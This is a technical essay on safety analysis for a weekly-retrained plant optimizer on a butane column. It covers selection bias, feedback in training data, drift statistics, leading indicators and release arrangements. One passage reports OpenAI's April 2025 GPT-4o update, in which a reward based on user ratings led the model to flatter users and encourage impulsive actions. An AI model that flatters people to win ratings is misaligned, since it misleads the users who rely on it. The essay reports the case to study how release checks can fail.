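A program can fail this way as easily as a person. Suppose the retraining job trains ten candidates each Sunday and passes on the one with the highest butane yield in the plant simulator. The simulator correctly records how far the cooling-water valve opened in each run, but the job doesn't use this number when selecting a candidate. Yield tends to rise with heat, and heat loads the condenser, so the job tends to select candidates that leave the condenser little spare capacity.

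Choosing the candidate with the highest simulated yield also favours candidates whose yield the simulator overestimates. If all ten are equally good and the simulator's yield errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the simulator will overstate the winner's yield by about 0.3 points on average. A penalty for high condenser load would help, but enough extra yield could still outweigh it. A fixed limit on the valve opening would reject the candidate whatever its yield.

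### From a Monday approval to a pressure alarm

The process engineer can overrule the job, but only by looking at something other than the score. For example, on a Monday in August, the tubes are fouled and the cooling water warms up every afternoon. The test report covers 200 simulated days. Average yield is up 0.6%, and no run reached the 5.0 bar trip. In 31 runs, all with fouled tubes and warm water, the cooling-water valve stayed fully open for more than an hour. The engineer also has the weekly summary, which correctly shows that the tubes are fouled.

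The engineer promotes the version at 10:00. The site's checklist requires a higher average yield and no simulated trips, and the version meets both conditions. The engineer has come to read "no trips" as "no hazards", and the 169 easy runs dominate the average, so it doesn't show how the version performed in the other 31. Management has also set a production target for the quarter, and rejecting the version would mean another week with the old one, which has a lower average yield.

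A rough model is enough to follow what happens next. Let $C$ be the largest load the condenser can take at 4.2 bar with its cooling-water valve fully open. Then the column settles at a pressure, in bar, of about

$$p = 4.2 + 0.25\,\max(0,\ L-C).$$

The pressure settles because vapour at higher pressure condenses at a higher temperature, so it gives up its heat to the water faster. The old version used 10.2 t/h of steam and a 70 °C feed, a load of 10.7. The new version moves in small steps to 11.2 t/h of steam and an 88 °C feed, a load of 12.6.

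| Time | Load | Condenser capacity at 4.2 bar | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, just before promotion | 10.7 | 12.8 | 4.2 bar |
| 11:00, new setpoints reached | 12.6 | 12.8 | 4.2 bar |
| 13:30, water warming | 12.6 | 12.2 | 4.3 bar |
| 14:45, alarm | 12.6 | 11.4 | 4.5 bar |
| 15:30, if nobody acts | 12.6 | 11.2 | 4.55 bar |

Nothing looks wrong for the first few hours, because the pressure loop compensates for the extra load by opening its valve, and the only alarm is on pressure. With the old version, the load would have stayed within the condenser's capacity all afternoon.

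The optimizer takes the column pressure as an input, but its training data contain hardly any examples of high pressure from which it could learn to back off. The pressure loop held the column at 4.2 bar for almost all of the 90 days the data cover.

When the alarm sounds at 14:45, the operators can suspend the optimizer and cut the steam to 10.0 t/h, which lowers the load to 11.4, just within what the condenser can take. The SIS would not have tripped in this scenario, because it trips only when the load is 3.2 above capacity. If a cooling-water pump had also failed that afternoon and cut capacity by another two units, the column would have reached the trip point. The analyst must include that possibility because STPA assumes the worst case.

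A checklist based on hazards would have rejected any version that kept the valve fully open in a run resembling current conditions. In a hot week, though, it might reject every candidate. The site would then keep running the old version, so somebody has to check that the old version passes the same test.

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing individual causes, such as "production target" or "fouled tubes", instead of writing a scenario. Each is an ordinary condition on the column, and a list wouldn't show how they combine with the checklist to produce an alarm.

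### Two groups changing the same column

In another scenario, both decisions are sensible. The cooling-water valve is wearing out, so on Wednesday the control engineers retune the pressure loop to move it less abruptly. The data scientists are preparing a version that raises steam in bigger steps, after finding in tests that the pressure loop absorbs them easily. The control engineers record their change in the DCS log, and the size of the steps is in the test report. Both records are accurate and available to both groups, but nobody is responsible for comparing them.

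Suppose each step of 0.5 t/h disturbs the pressure by $b=0.15$ bar, and the loop then removes the disturbance exponentially with time constant $\tau$. If the optimizer takes $n$ steps in the same direction, five minutes apart, the pressure just after the last step is above its setpoint by

$$\Delta p = b\,\frac{1-r^{\,n}}{1-r},\qquad r=e^{-5/\tau}.$$

With the original tuning, $\tau$ is 2 minutes, and six steps that raise the steam flow from 9 to 12 t/h push the pressure to about 4.36 bar. After the retuning, $\tau$ is 8 minutes, and each step arrives before the column has recovered from the last. The same six steps then push the pressure just over 4.5 bar and the alarm sounds, even though the condenser has enough capacity for the final load.

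Leveson and Thomas treat a loop's tuning as an assumption about how the process responds. The new optimizer version was built on a similar assumption about the loop, which the retuning made false. They also warn that controllers working in parallel on one process may make assumptions about each other's actions. If the control engineers respond to the alarm by speeding the loop up again while the data scientists restrict the optimizer to tiny steps, the next version may be too slow to add heat when a butane-rich feed arrives.

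One remedy is to suspend updates whenever the pressure loop is retuned, until the data scientists have repeated their tests with the new settings. Waiting for all the data from the old tuning to leave the 90-day archive would take much longer, almost three months.

### Versions that arrive without approval

Leveson and Thomas include scenarios in which a controller never sends a control action, but the equipment behaves as if it had. On the column, this could happen after the process engineer correctly rejects a candidate because it overloads the condenser. The file stays in a shared folder, and the column's server loads the newest file in that folder whenever it starts. When an IT administrator restarts the server to install a security patch, the rejected version starts running the column.

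Better test reports or a more careful engineer would not prevent this, because the server doesn't read the record where the engineer marks a rejection. The server has to refuse any file that hasn't been approved, for example by checking for a digital signature that only the release program can add. The same check would stop a vendor's patch or a file that an engineer copied by hand to fix a format error. It would also hinder attackers, whom Leveson and Thomas add to such scenarios when an analysis covers security.

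A signature proves only that someone approved a particular file. If the file's behaviour depends on a separate settings file that anyone can edit, people can still change that behaviour without approval.

### Three updates outside learned plant control

Published accounts of a retrained optimizer causing a plant alarm seem hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of update.

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically. Krebs (2008) reported in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that an engineer had installed an update on a business-network computer that monitored data from one of the plant's control systems. The update synchronised data between the two systems, and when the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The engineer didn't know it would do either, although the company's technicians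 knew that computers on the two networks could communicate in both directions. Krebs also reported that the safety systems wrongly interpreted the missing data as a fall in cooling water. However, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records a real loss of feedwater. The water fell to about 60 inches below the instrument's zero mark, some 90 inches above the top of the fuel, and emergency systems began working to restore the level as it fell. The notice is the better evidence for the water level, but it lists the cause as still under investigation, so the link to the update depends on Krebs's newspaper account. The incident supports tracing every route into a control system, including routes that nobody thinks of as control. It isn't evidence about learned models, because the update reset data and didn't change a policy for choosing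 setpoints.

CrowdStrike, a security company, had two routes for updating the program that protects its customers' Windows computers. Software releases were tested extensively, then went to the company's own machines and early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a lighter route for "Rapid Response Content", configuration data that specified which behaviour the software should look for. On 19 July 2024, an update sent by this lighter route crashed computers around the world, 8.5 million of them according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the content's definition called for 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value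 for the last input, so the mismatch did no harm until new content needed to read it. CrowdStrike had trusted the new content partly because previous updates had worked. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes and later added staged release and more customer control. An optimizer could fail similarly if its tests never vary one of its inputs. But CrowdStrike sent its machine-learning models by the software release route, and this failure was an ordinary programming error with immediate effects, whereas a poor optimizer may run for weeks before a change in the weather reveals the problem. Staged release is also harder for a plant with only one column.

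The closest parallel to the Monday approval is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Before release, the automated tests had generally looked good and a small trial group had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' impressions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes which looked beneficial separately had together weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy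 in check. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about a day, and has since committed to letting behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. The engineer on the column had better information than OpenAI, because 31 test runs pointed to a specific hazard, while OpenAI's testers had only a vague unease. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier releases made testers uneasy and turned out fine, so the case doesn't show how much weight such unease deserves. A chatbot also has no pressure alarm or independent trip, and OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to be sure that something was wrong.

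## Checking what the people who update the model learn about the plant

On that Monday in August, the process engineer misjudged accurate reports. In other cases the reports are late, incomplete or misleading, and even a careful engineer makes the same mistake. Thomas classifies these cases as Class 2 scenarios. An analyst can find them by going back through the unsafe updates and checking what information reaches the person or program responsible for each.

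### Four questions for each unsafe update

For each entry, the analyst asks what the update controller needs to know to avoid the unsafe action, which signal provides that information, how late the signal arrives, and what it leaves out.

An engineer might reverse a version too late because they don't know that the cooling-water valve has no travel left. In this example, the valve has been fully open since noon on Saturday. The DCS records its position continuously and the operators can see it, but the engineer gets only a weekly average, at 8:00 on Monday. If the valve was 70% open until Saturday noon and fully open for the next 44 hours, the average is 78%. That figure arrives almost two days after the valve opened fully, and it doesn't show that the valve has no travel left. A count of the hours with the valve fully open, sent on Saturday to someone who can act on it, would fix both problems.

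The answers are different for the engineer who promotes no new version after a crew has plugged leaking condenser tubes. This engineer lacks the condenser's new capacity. The only signal is a maintenance record, "leak repaired, six tubes plugged", which goes to the maintenance planners about a week later. The record doesn't include the capacity and never reaches the engineer, so the site has to create a channel to the engineer.

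The hardest of the four questions is what a signal leaves out, because a missing warning looks the same as good news. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives the example of the Texas City refinery accident. The operators believed the liquid in a unit was below the proper threshold, and the unit had no sensors above its maximum fill level to show them otherwise.

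### Where the information goes

The example column has nine channels through which somebody could learn how the optimizer is behaving. The delays and gaps below are plausible for this column, but another site would have to work out its own.

| Channel | Usual recipient | Delay | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian data (the archive of plant measurements) | Data scientists, retraining job | Up to a week | No reasons for any change; nothing on quantities without a sensor, such as scale in the tubes |
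| Operator overrides | Shift supervisor | Minutes | The time of the switch-off but not the reason; no trace of operators who leave the optimizer on and compensate with the reflux |
| Limits reached | Control engineers | Days | Steam at its 12 t/h limit doesn't show how much more the optimizer would have used; a fully open valve doesn't show how much cooling is lacking |
| Alarms | Operators | Seconds; monthly totals for management | Nothing below 4.5 bar; totals from before and after a change of threshold aren't comparable |
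| SIS trips | Operators, safety engineers | Seconds; written report after weeks | Too rare to show a trend; a year without a trip is compatible with a very small margin |
| Shift logs | Next shift | Up to 12 hours | Free text that the retraining job doesn't read; no mention of workarounds that everyone is used to |
| Near-miss reports | Safety department | Weeks | Only events that somebody noticed and was willing to report; seldom the optimizer's version |
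| Maintenance records | Maintenance planners | Days to weeks | The work but not its effect on capacity; sometimes the date of the paperwork instead of the date of the job |
| Drift statistics | Data scientists | Weeks | Recorded inputs only; averages that hide rare conditions |

None of these channels reaches the process engineer, who relies on a test report and a weekly summary that other people compile. Forwarding everything to the engineer would probably not help. Leveson reports that NASA's space shuttle programme collected 600 metrics a month just before the loss of *Columbia*, and that none of them helped predict it. It is better to start from the unsafe updates and forward only what the engineer needs to avoid each one.

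One easy improvement is to attach the optimizer's version number to every override, alarm and near-miss report. Three overrides in a month may be normal, but three in the first two days of a new version are a reason to examine that version.

### Why data from a controlled plant mislead

Historian data have the most influence of the nine channels because every new version of the optimizer is trained on them. Even complete and accurate historian data can lead to wrong conclusions about the plant.

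On a hot afternoon the cooling-water valve is fully open, so a change in steam changes the pressure. Let $u$ be the change in steam flow in t/h, $y$ the change in pressure in bar, and $d$ the pressure rise that warmer cooling water would cause by itself. Then

$$y = g\,u + d .$$

Take $g$ as 0.2 bar per t/h, a round figure close to the 0.25 in the earlier pressure model. Experienced operators watch the water temperature and cut the steam before the pressure can rise, by $k=5$ t/h for each bar they expect, so $u=-k\,d$. Substituting $d=-u/k$ gives

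$$y=\Big(g-\frac1k\Big)u=(0.2-0.2)\,u=0 .$$

Whenever the water would have raised the pressure by 0.1 bar, the operators cut the steam by 0.5 t/h and the pressure stayed where it was, so a regression of pressure on steam has a slope of zero. The archive holds many steam changes, none followed by a pressure change, and a version of the optimizer trained on it will treat extra steam as harmless. If the operators had cut the steam by only half as much ($k=2.5$), the slope would be −0.2, and extra steam would seem to lower the pressure.

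Including the water temperature as an input would help only if the operators sometimes depart from their rule. Otherwise the temperature and the operators' actions always change together, and their effects can't be separated using the archive.

Control engineers have studied this problem for half a century as closed-loop identification, which means estimating how a process behaves from data recorded while a controller was acting on it. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, showed that some standard methods, applied directly to such data, return the inverse of the controller instead of the process. On the column, for example, if the steam follows the pressure itself, by $u=-K\,y$, every data point lies on the line $y=-u/K$ whatever the value of $g$, so the fitted line describes the operators and gives no information about the column.

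More data does not fix this problem. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives students 10,000 measurements from a simple controlled system. When fitted to them, one common type of model, which doesn't describe the disturbances, differs greatly from the true system even though its structure for the process is correct. Another method produces a false peak in the system's response with a narrow uncertainty band around it, so an engineer who didn't know the true system could easily believe the peak was real.

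A model that also described the disturbances came very close to the true system on the same measurements. Enqvist's lecture in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives two conditions for this direct approach to work. The data must contain enough variation, for example from a changing setpoint, and the model must be flexible enough to represent both the process and its disturbances. The error is small if the disturbances are described well, if feedback causes little of the input's movement, or if the input moves a lot compared with the noise. The hot-afternoon data fail the first condition, so a better description of the disturbances would not make them adequate.

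*Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that a neural network fitted directly to data from a feedback-stabilized system can also miss the true process, even with an infinite amount of it.

Forssell and Ljung (1999) returned to the subject in *Closed-loop identification revisited*, more than twenty years after the first of these papers, and it is still active. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, found that experiments with the old controller running give the best result if the model can represent the system exactly and its purpose is to design a controller. The work on this subject is therefore not a reason for engineers to switch the controller off to collect data. However, the 1996 finding concerns planned experiments, whereas a plant's archive mostly records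 people trying to keep things steady.

### Three ways to learn what steam does, and their costs

The most reliable remedy is for the engineers to make test moves, changing the steam flow at random times regardless of the pressure. Suppose they add test moves of 0.5 t/h up or down to the operators' usual corrections, which are about the same size. An ordinary regression on the combined steam flow still gives only 0.1 bar per t/h, half the true effect. An analysis that uses only the part of the steam and pressure changes caused by the test moves gives the correct 0.2.

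Statisticians call a signal used in this way an instrument, and *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses a known test signal as an instrument to remove the bias. This method requires a separate record of the test moves, because the historian stores only the total steam flow.

Test moves take time. If other disturbances change the pressure by about 0.1 bar during each one-hour test, the standard error of the estimated effect after $N$ tests is

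$$\frac{0.1}{0.5\sqrt N}\ \text{bar per t/h}.$$

Sixteen tests reduce it to 0.05, which is enough to show that the effect isn't zero. Reducing it to 0.02 takes 100 tests, or about four days of testing, all of it on hot afternoons. The tests also carry some risk, because each upward move adds 0.1 bar when the valve is already at its limit, a third of the distance from normal pressure to the alarm. Downward moves are safer for the condenser but may leave butane in the pentane.

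Known disturbances can serve as tests that nobody has to plan. When the site's boiler fails and every unit has to reduce its steam for an hour, the cause of the reduction is unrelated to the column's pressure, so the reduction works as a test. But such events are rare, and somebody has to record why the steam fell. They may also disturb other equipment, such as the preheater, at the same time.

The remaining option is to build physical constraints into the model. Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, studied a heat exchanger whose controller compensates for fouling, which hides it from anyone watching only the controlled temperature. They showed that engineers can't identify the complete behaviour of the exchanger and its controller from ordinary operating data unless someone varies the setpoint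 and the inlet temperature. Engineers can still estimate the heat-transfer coefficient, which falls as fouling builds up, if the model has to obey the energy balance and they already know the flows, volumes and surface area.

In their simulations, a network with the energy balance built in learned the coefficient from data collected while the controller was running. It then predicted temperatures well with the controller removed, whereas a network trained with only a penalty for violating the balance did poorly. The column's condenser is also a heat exchanger, so a similar estimate would supply the number missing from the historian. The site might have to buy sensors for the cooling water's flow and outlet temperature, and the equations would have to change because vapour condenses on one side. The proof assumes a simpler controller than most plants use, and so far the evidence comes from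 simulation.

Even good methods leave some error on a nonlinear plant like the column, whose response isn't proportional to its inputs. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) trains a network on the external setpoint instead of the measured input. This greatly reduces the bias, but the method is guaranteed to converge on the right answer only for linear systems.

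### Versions that learn from their predecessors' data

So far the operators have been the ones cutting the steam. When the optimizer does it, each version affects the data that the next one learns from. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, which makes a default more likely. A plant optimizer tends to make the events it predicts less likely, because it acts to prevent them.

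Suppose the optimizer predicts the afternoon pressure rise from the weather alone and cuts the steam by just enough to cancel the predicted rise. On hot afternoons, the pressure would rise by 0.3 bar without a cut. A version that correctly predicts this rise prevents it. If the next version is trained only on data from that period, it learns that hot afternoons bring no pressure rise, so it predicts none and cuts nothing. The pressure then rises by 0.3 bar, the version after that predicts 0.3 bar again, and the predictions keep alternating with each retraining.

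Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. They also stress that a stable model need not be the best one, and in the column it is far from the best. The column's 90-day archive mixes data from about thirteen weekly versions, which damps the swings, and the prediction settles at 0.15 bar. The optimizer then cuts enough steam to remove half of the 0.3 bar, and the pressure rises by 0.15 bar as predicted. The forecast therefore passes every test, even though the column goes halfway to its alarm every hot afternoon.

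Later work has looked at models with a strong influence on their own data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may then not exist, or may be infeasible to compute. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle anyway. If $s$ is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, $\beta$ the strength of the model's influence and $\delta$ the size of the penalty, each new prediction is

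$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+\beta f_t}{1+\delta},$$

and the sequence converges when $|\beta|<1+\delta$. For the version that learns only from its immediate predecessor, $s=0.3$ bar and $\beta=-1$. A penalty of $\delta=1$ stops the swings, but the prediction settles at 0.1 bar while the pressure rises by 0.2. Hardt's theorem promises convergence to the direction of the stable part and not to its size. That may be enough for ranking videos, which is one of the paper's examples, but the column's alarm depends on the size.

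Hardt also gives a way to measure the influence, $\beta$. With no penalty, $\beta$ is the ratio of one change in the prediction to the change before it, so a data scientist could calculate it in minutes from three successive versions. But Hardt points out that the ratio is reliable only if nothing else changes in the meantime. This condition doesn't hold on the column, because the condenser is fouling.

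The theory still holds if each version changes how often a condition occurs, but not if a version removes the condition from the data altogether. A plant optimizer can easily remove one, as earlier versions did by never trying steam flows above 10 t/h. It is safer to give the model the steam flow as an input, so that it predicts the pressure for a given flow, and to learn the effect of steam from test moves.

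### What a drift statistic can hide

Drift statistics are supposed to warn the data scientists that the plant has moved away from the training data. A common one, the population stability index, comes from banking, where it compares today's loan applicants with those on whom a bank built its credit model. If a category has share $q_j$ of the training data and share $P_j$ of recent data, the index is

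$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_j (P_j-q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}.$$

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change.

Suppose the column receives three kinds of feed. In the training data, pentane-rich feed accounts for 50% of the hours, mixed feed for 30% and butane-rich feed, which loads the condenser most, for 20%. In recent weeks the shares have been 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is

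$$(-0.2)\ln 0.6+0+(0.2)\ln 2\approx 0.10+0.14=0.24 ,$$

just under the threshold for a substantial change, although the column now spends twice as many hours on its hardest feed. The index would also be 0.24 if the shares had moved the other way, from the new values back to the old, and the column's work had become easier. It measures how different two sets of shares are and contains nothing about which feed is dangerous.

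Other measures lead to a different conclusion about the same numbers. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) includes one that takes the largest relative change in any category. The user decides in advance how large a change is too large, and here the largest is 1.0, a doubling. The paper also proposes a weighted average of effect sizes, with 0.1 as the limit for practical importance. For the column, this average is 0.3.

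Lowering the threshold to 0.2, the value Singh (2026) used in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, would have caught the change in feed, but it can cause false alarms when there are few samples. Singh tested the index on census data with no drift. With 50 samples a day it raised a false alarm on all 30 days, and with 200 it did so on 1.6 days on average. If the column's laboratory analyses the feed once per shift, it produces far fewer than 50 samples a day. The automatic instruments produce 288 five-minute readings a day, but neighbouring readings are nearly the same, so they amount to fewer than 288 independent samples.

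Formal statistical tests fail in the other direction when data are plentiful. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a shift from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000 is highly significant but of no practical interest. A detector that never raises a false alarm may be insensitive. One of the five detectors that Singh compared hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly all the real shifts.

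Monitoring whether the model's predictions have become worse seems more sensible. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when the model's average loss since monitoring began exceeds its normal level by too much, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. On the column, this would catch a fouled condenser that doesn't show up in any input statistic. But an average over a long period responds slowly: after 40 good weeks, four weeks with double the usual loss raise it by only 9%. An average over all feeds can also hide large errors on the feed that matters. If the pressure error is 0.15 bar on butane-rich feed and 0.02 bar on everything else, an increase in the share of butane-rich feed from 20% to 40% raises the average error only from 0.046 to 0.072 bar. Tracking the error separately for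 each feed would show the problem immediately.

Refineries have begun to connect such measures to updates. The software vendor KBC, writing in the trade magazine PTQ (2026), describes a pilot that began in early 2024 at a 400,000-barrel-a-day refinery. A "health index" for each plant simulator combined its prediction errors, data quality and calibration history. When the index crossed a threshold, the software started recalibration and notified the engineers. KBC's listed benefits are projections, and the article doesn't concern learned optimizers. On the column, this arrangement could hide fouling. A growing gap between predicted and measured pressure is evidence of fouling, and automatic recalibration would close the gap while the tubes stayed dirty. The engineers should therefore see what the recalibration changed as well as the improved index.

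### When the correction arrives after the alarm

Even a correct signal may come too late. Suppose the cooling-water valve is now fully open every afternoon, and further fouling adds 0.05 bar a week to the pressure at unchanged steam. The pressure starts at 4.2 bar, so it reaches the 4.5 bar alarm after

$$\frac{4.5-4.2}{0.05}=6\ \text{weeks}.$$

Weather alone moves the average afternoon pressure by about 0.1 bar from week to week, so the data scientists don't count a rise as drift until it reaches 0.2 bar, which takes four weeks. Retraining and simulator tests take another week. The new version has an added input for the condenser's condition, so the engineers need two weeks to review the new version. The whole update takes seven weeks, but the alarm sounds in the sixth. With a full MOC review, which takes three weeks instead of two, the update would take eight.

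Each step in this sequence is reasonable by itself, so people may not notice how long the whole sequence takes. With three weeks for retraining and review, detection can take at most three weeks, and it must take less to leave any margin.

The ordinary Sunday retraining doesn't solve the problem, because it uses 90 days of data, mostly from before the rise. When the pressure has risen by 0.3 bar, the average rise over the 90 days is only 0.07 bar. A shorter archive would follow the condenser more closely, but it would cover fewer feeds and a narrower range of weather.

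Watching a different signal helps more than hurrying the reviewers. Before the valve was fully open, the same fouling showed up as a gradual increase in its opening. If that increase was three percentage points a week, the valve took ten weeks to go from 70% to 100%. The pressure didn't change during that time, so someone watching the valve would have had ten more weeks of warning than someone watching the pressure.

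The control engineers can also act before the new version is ready. If they lower the optimizer's steam limit so that it uses 1 t/h less, the pressure falls by 0.2 bar, which gives them four more weeks. They have to lower the preheat limit too, or the optimizer may replace the missing steam with hotter feed.

Raising the alarm threshold to 4.6 bar would only remove the warning, though it would appear to give the plant two more weeks. Leveson describes such a change at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, before the toxic gas release of 1984. When the people running the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept a reactive chemical cool, they also raised the high-temperature alarm's threshold, and so lost the chance of an early warning.

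### The hours that filters remove

Before training, the retraining job removes data that look unrepresentative. It usually leaves out hours when the optimizer was switched off, since the optimizer wasn't making the decisions, and hours with readings far outside the normal range, since an instrument may have failed. Hammond and colleagues found that a network that keeps learning during a sensor failure will fit itself to the false readings.

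But operators switch the optimizer off when they don't trust it, and pressures are abnormal when the column is in trouble. Suppose that during 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the operators ran the column by hand for 60 hot-afternoon hours, and the job discarded another 30 hours because the pressure was above 4.4 bar. The job would report keeping 96% of the data. If the valve was fully open for 100 hours, including the 90 missing hours, the job kept only 10% of the hours that could show what an overloaded condenser does.

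By deleting the hours of manual control, the retraining job also discards some of the data that could separate the column's behaviour from the effects of the optimizer's control rule. Gustavsson and colleagues give an example in which a process cannot be identified under a single fixed control rule, even if the analyst knows the rule, because many different models fit the data equally well. Switching between two rules removes the ambiguity. On the column, an operator who takes over from the optimizer provides the second rule.

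It is better to label the data than to delete them. The data scientists can still exclude a failed thermometer's readings from training, but hours of manual control or real high pressure should stay in the archive with the reason for any exclusion. Even when there are too few of these hours to train on, they make good test cases. The approver's test report should give the number of excluded hours and the conditions in which they occurred, because a percentage alone would not show the pattern.

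### Writing assumptions down and checking them

Each of these defects involves an assumption, such as that past data show the effect of steam, and nobody was responsible for checking whether it still held. Leveson proposes building early warnings from such assumptions. These warnings, called assumption-based leading indicators, are signs that an assumption on which safety depends has failed or is weakening. Each indicator specifies the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it is false.

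The assumptions come from the hazard analysis. Leveson selects those that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely they are to fail. People tend to judge a failure unlikely if they can't easily imagine its cause, or if believing in it would conflict with their other goals. They are more likely to act on a warning if they agreed on the response beforehand.

For changes that a site can foresee, Leveson uses the term signpost. A signpost is an event, such as new construction, that triggers a planned response, which may be an MOC review. Plugging a condenser tube would be a good signpost for the column. The indicators are for changes that nobody schedules. Three of them would cover much of what has gone wrong so far:

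| Assumption | How to check it | When | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned how steam affects pressure | Make 16 one-hour steam cuts of 0.5 t/h at random times on afternoons with the valve fully open; compare the measured effect with the model's prediction | Every month in the hot season | The process engineer rejects any version that predicts less than half the measured effect; control engineers restrict steam to flows already tested |
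| An update can arrive before the pressure alarm | Divide the pressure left below 4.5 bar by the weekly rise at comparable steam; compare the result with the time that retraining and review now take | Every Monday | If the time left isn't longer than the time needed, control engineers lower the steam and preheat limits the same day |
| The training data include the difficult hours | For each feed, and for hours with the valve fully open, compare the hours in the plant's records with those in the training set | Every Sunday, before training | If more than a quarter are missing from any group, the process engineer promotes nothing until the candidate has passed tests on the missing hours |

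In the fouling example, the second indicator triggers action after three weeks. By then the pressure has risen by 0.15 bar and three weeks remain before the alarm. Retraining and review would take all of that time. Weather could account for much of a rise that small, so the evidence is weaker than the data scientists would want before redesigning the model. But it is enough to justify lowering the steam limit, which the engineers can undo the following week. In the meantime, they need to watch the product analyser in case the column gets too little heat.

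This indicator also covers slow reviews. In one of Leveson's examples, engineers may begin to work around an independent safety authority at NASA if its approvals start to take longer, so the approval time is worth monitoring. On the column, if a review grows from two weeks to four, the Monday check will require lower limits sooner, which will probably lead someone to ask why.

The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. Leveson reports a trial of a related method at a drinking-water plant, where analysts identified 43 warning signs. The staff were already using six of them, and they adopted fourteen of the 43 into the plant's safety management system. The trial shows that the method finds signs experienced people consider useful, but not that the signs predict accidents. Leveson also documented the assumptions behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system without unreasonable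 effort, but acknowledges that this experience is anecdotal.

The method depends on somebody thinking of the assumption and somebody acting when it fails. Leveson suggests that responsibility for the checks may have to lie with people who aren't under pressure to meet the project's other goals. The column's process engineer is responsible for a quarterly production target that lower steam limits would make harder to meet, so the control engineers are a better choice for the Monday check. At Bhopal, an audit two years before the release found that many of the safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone fixed them.

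## Choosing how much of the update process to automate

On the example column, a program trains a new version every Sunday and an engineer decides on Monday whether to release it. Some other plants never change the model, while at least one company lets software retrain its models and put them into service without human approval.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who or what releases a new version | Rough time from training to use |
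|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nobody, after the first release | No new versions |
| Occasional updates by engineers | Engineers and their managers, often around a turnaround | Weeks to months |
| Automatic retraining, human release | A named approver | Hours to days |
| Automatic retraining and release | A program, using thresholds that people have set | Minutes to hours |
| Learning while in control | The learning program, with every adjustment | None |

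Whichever arrangement a plant chooses, its staff should settle the rules before the first update is due. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, call for plants to fix in advance how often or by what criteria they will update a model, and how they will test each update and decide on it. Retraining outside live operation counts as a new round of development, so the quality checks on the original data, model and software apply again. A model that passes them still needs change management, because introducing it can disrupt the equipment and procedures around it.

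With a frozen model, nobody can promote a bad version. Reviewers can study the model at length, operators learn how it behaves, and each month of good operation is evidence that the next will go well, as long as the plant stays the same. But the butane column changes as its condenser fouls, and the old version can stay in use too long because nobody acts. A frozen model therefore still needs an owner who can suspend it.

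It also helps if the program can recognise unfamiliar conditions. The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes a trial by the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks, in which an optimizer was to write its settings straight to the plant. One requirement was that the program indicate whether the plant was within the range its training covered.

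Engineers who update a model once or twice a year usually know why they are changing it. They can time the change to follow a turnaround and spend weeks on tests. But the model then takes in a year of plant changes at once, so the setpoints may move a long way when the new version takes over. Only two or three people, some of them at the vendor, may know how to retrain the model.

Automatic retraining with human release keeps a recent candidate ready, and the approver can consider facts that no test includes, such as a cooling-water pump that is out for repair. But approvers can fall into the habit of looking only at the test results, and their approval then adds about half a day of delay without adding a check. On the example column, the engineer who approved the August version had the evidence to refuse it but followed the checklist.

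A program that also makes the release decision applies the same rule at any hour and regardless of production pressure, but it doesn't check anything the rule leaves out. People still make the release decision, but they do so in advance, when they set the thresholds. If a data scientist lowers the minimum simulated yield from 97% to 96%, every later version that scores 96.5% goes into service. An analyst should therefore treat a threshold change as a separate control action, with a larger effect than any single promotion.

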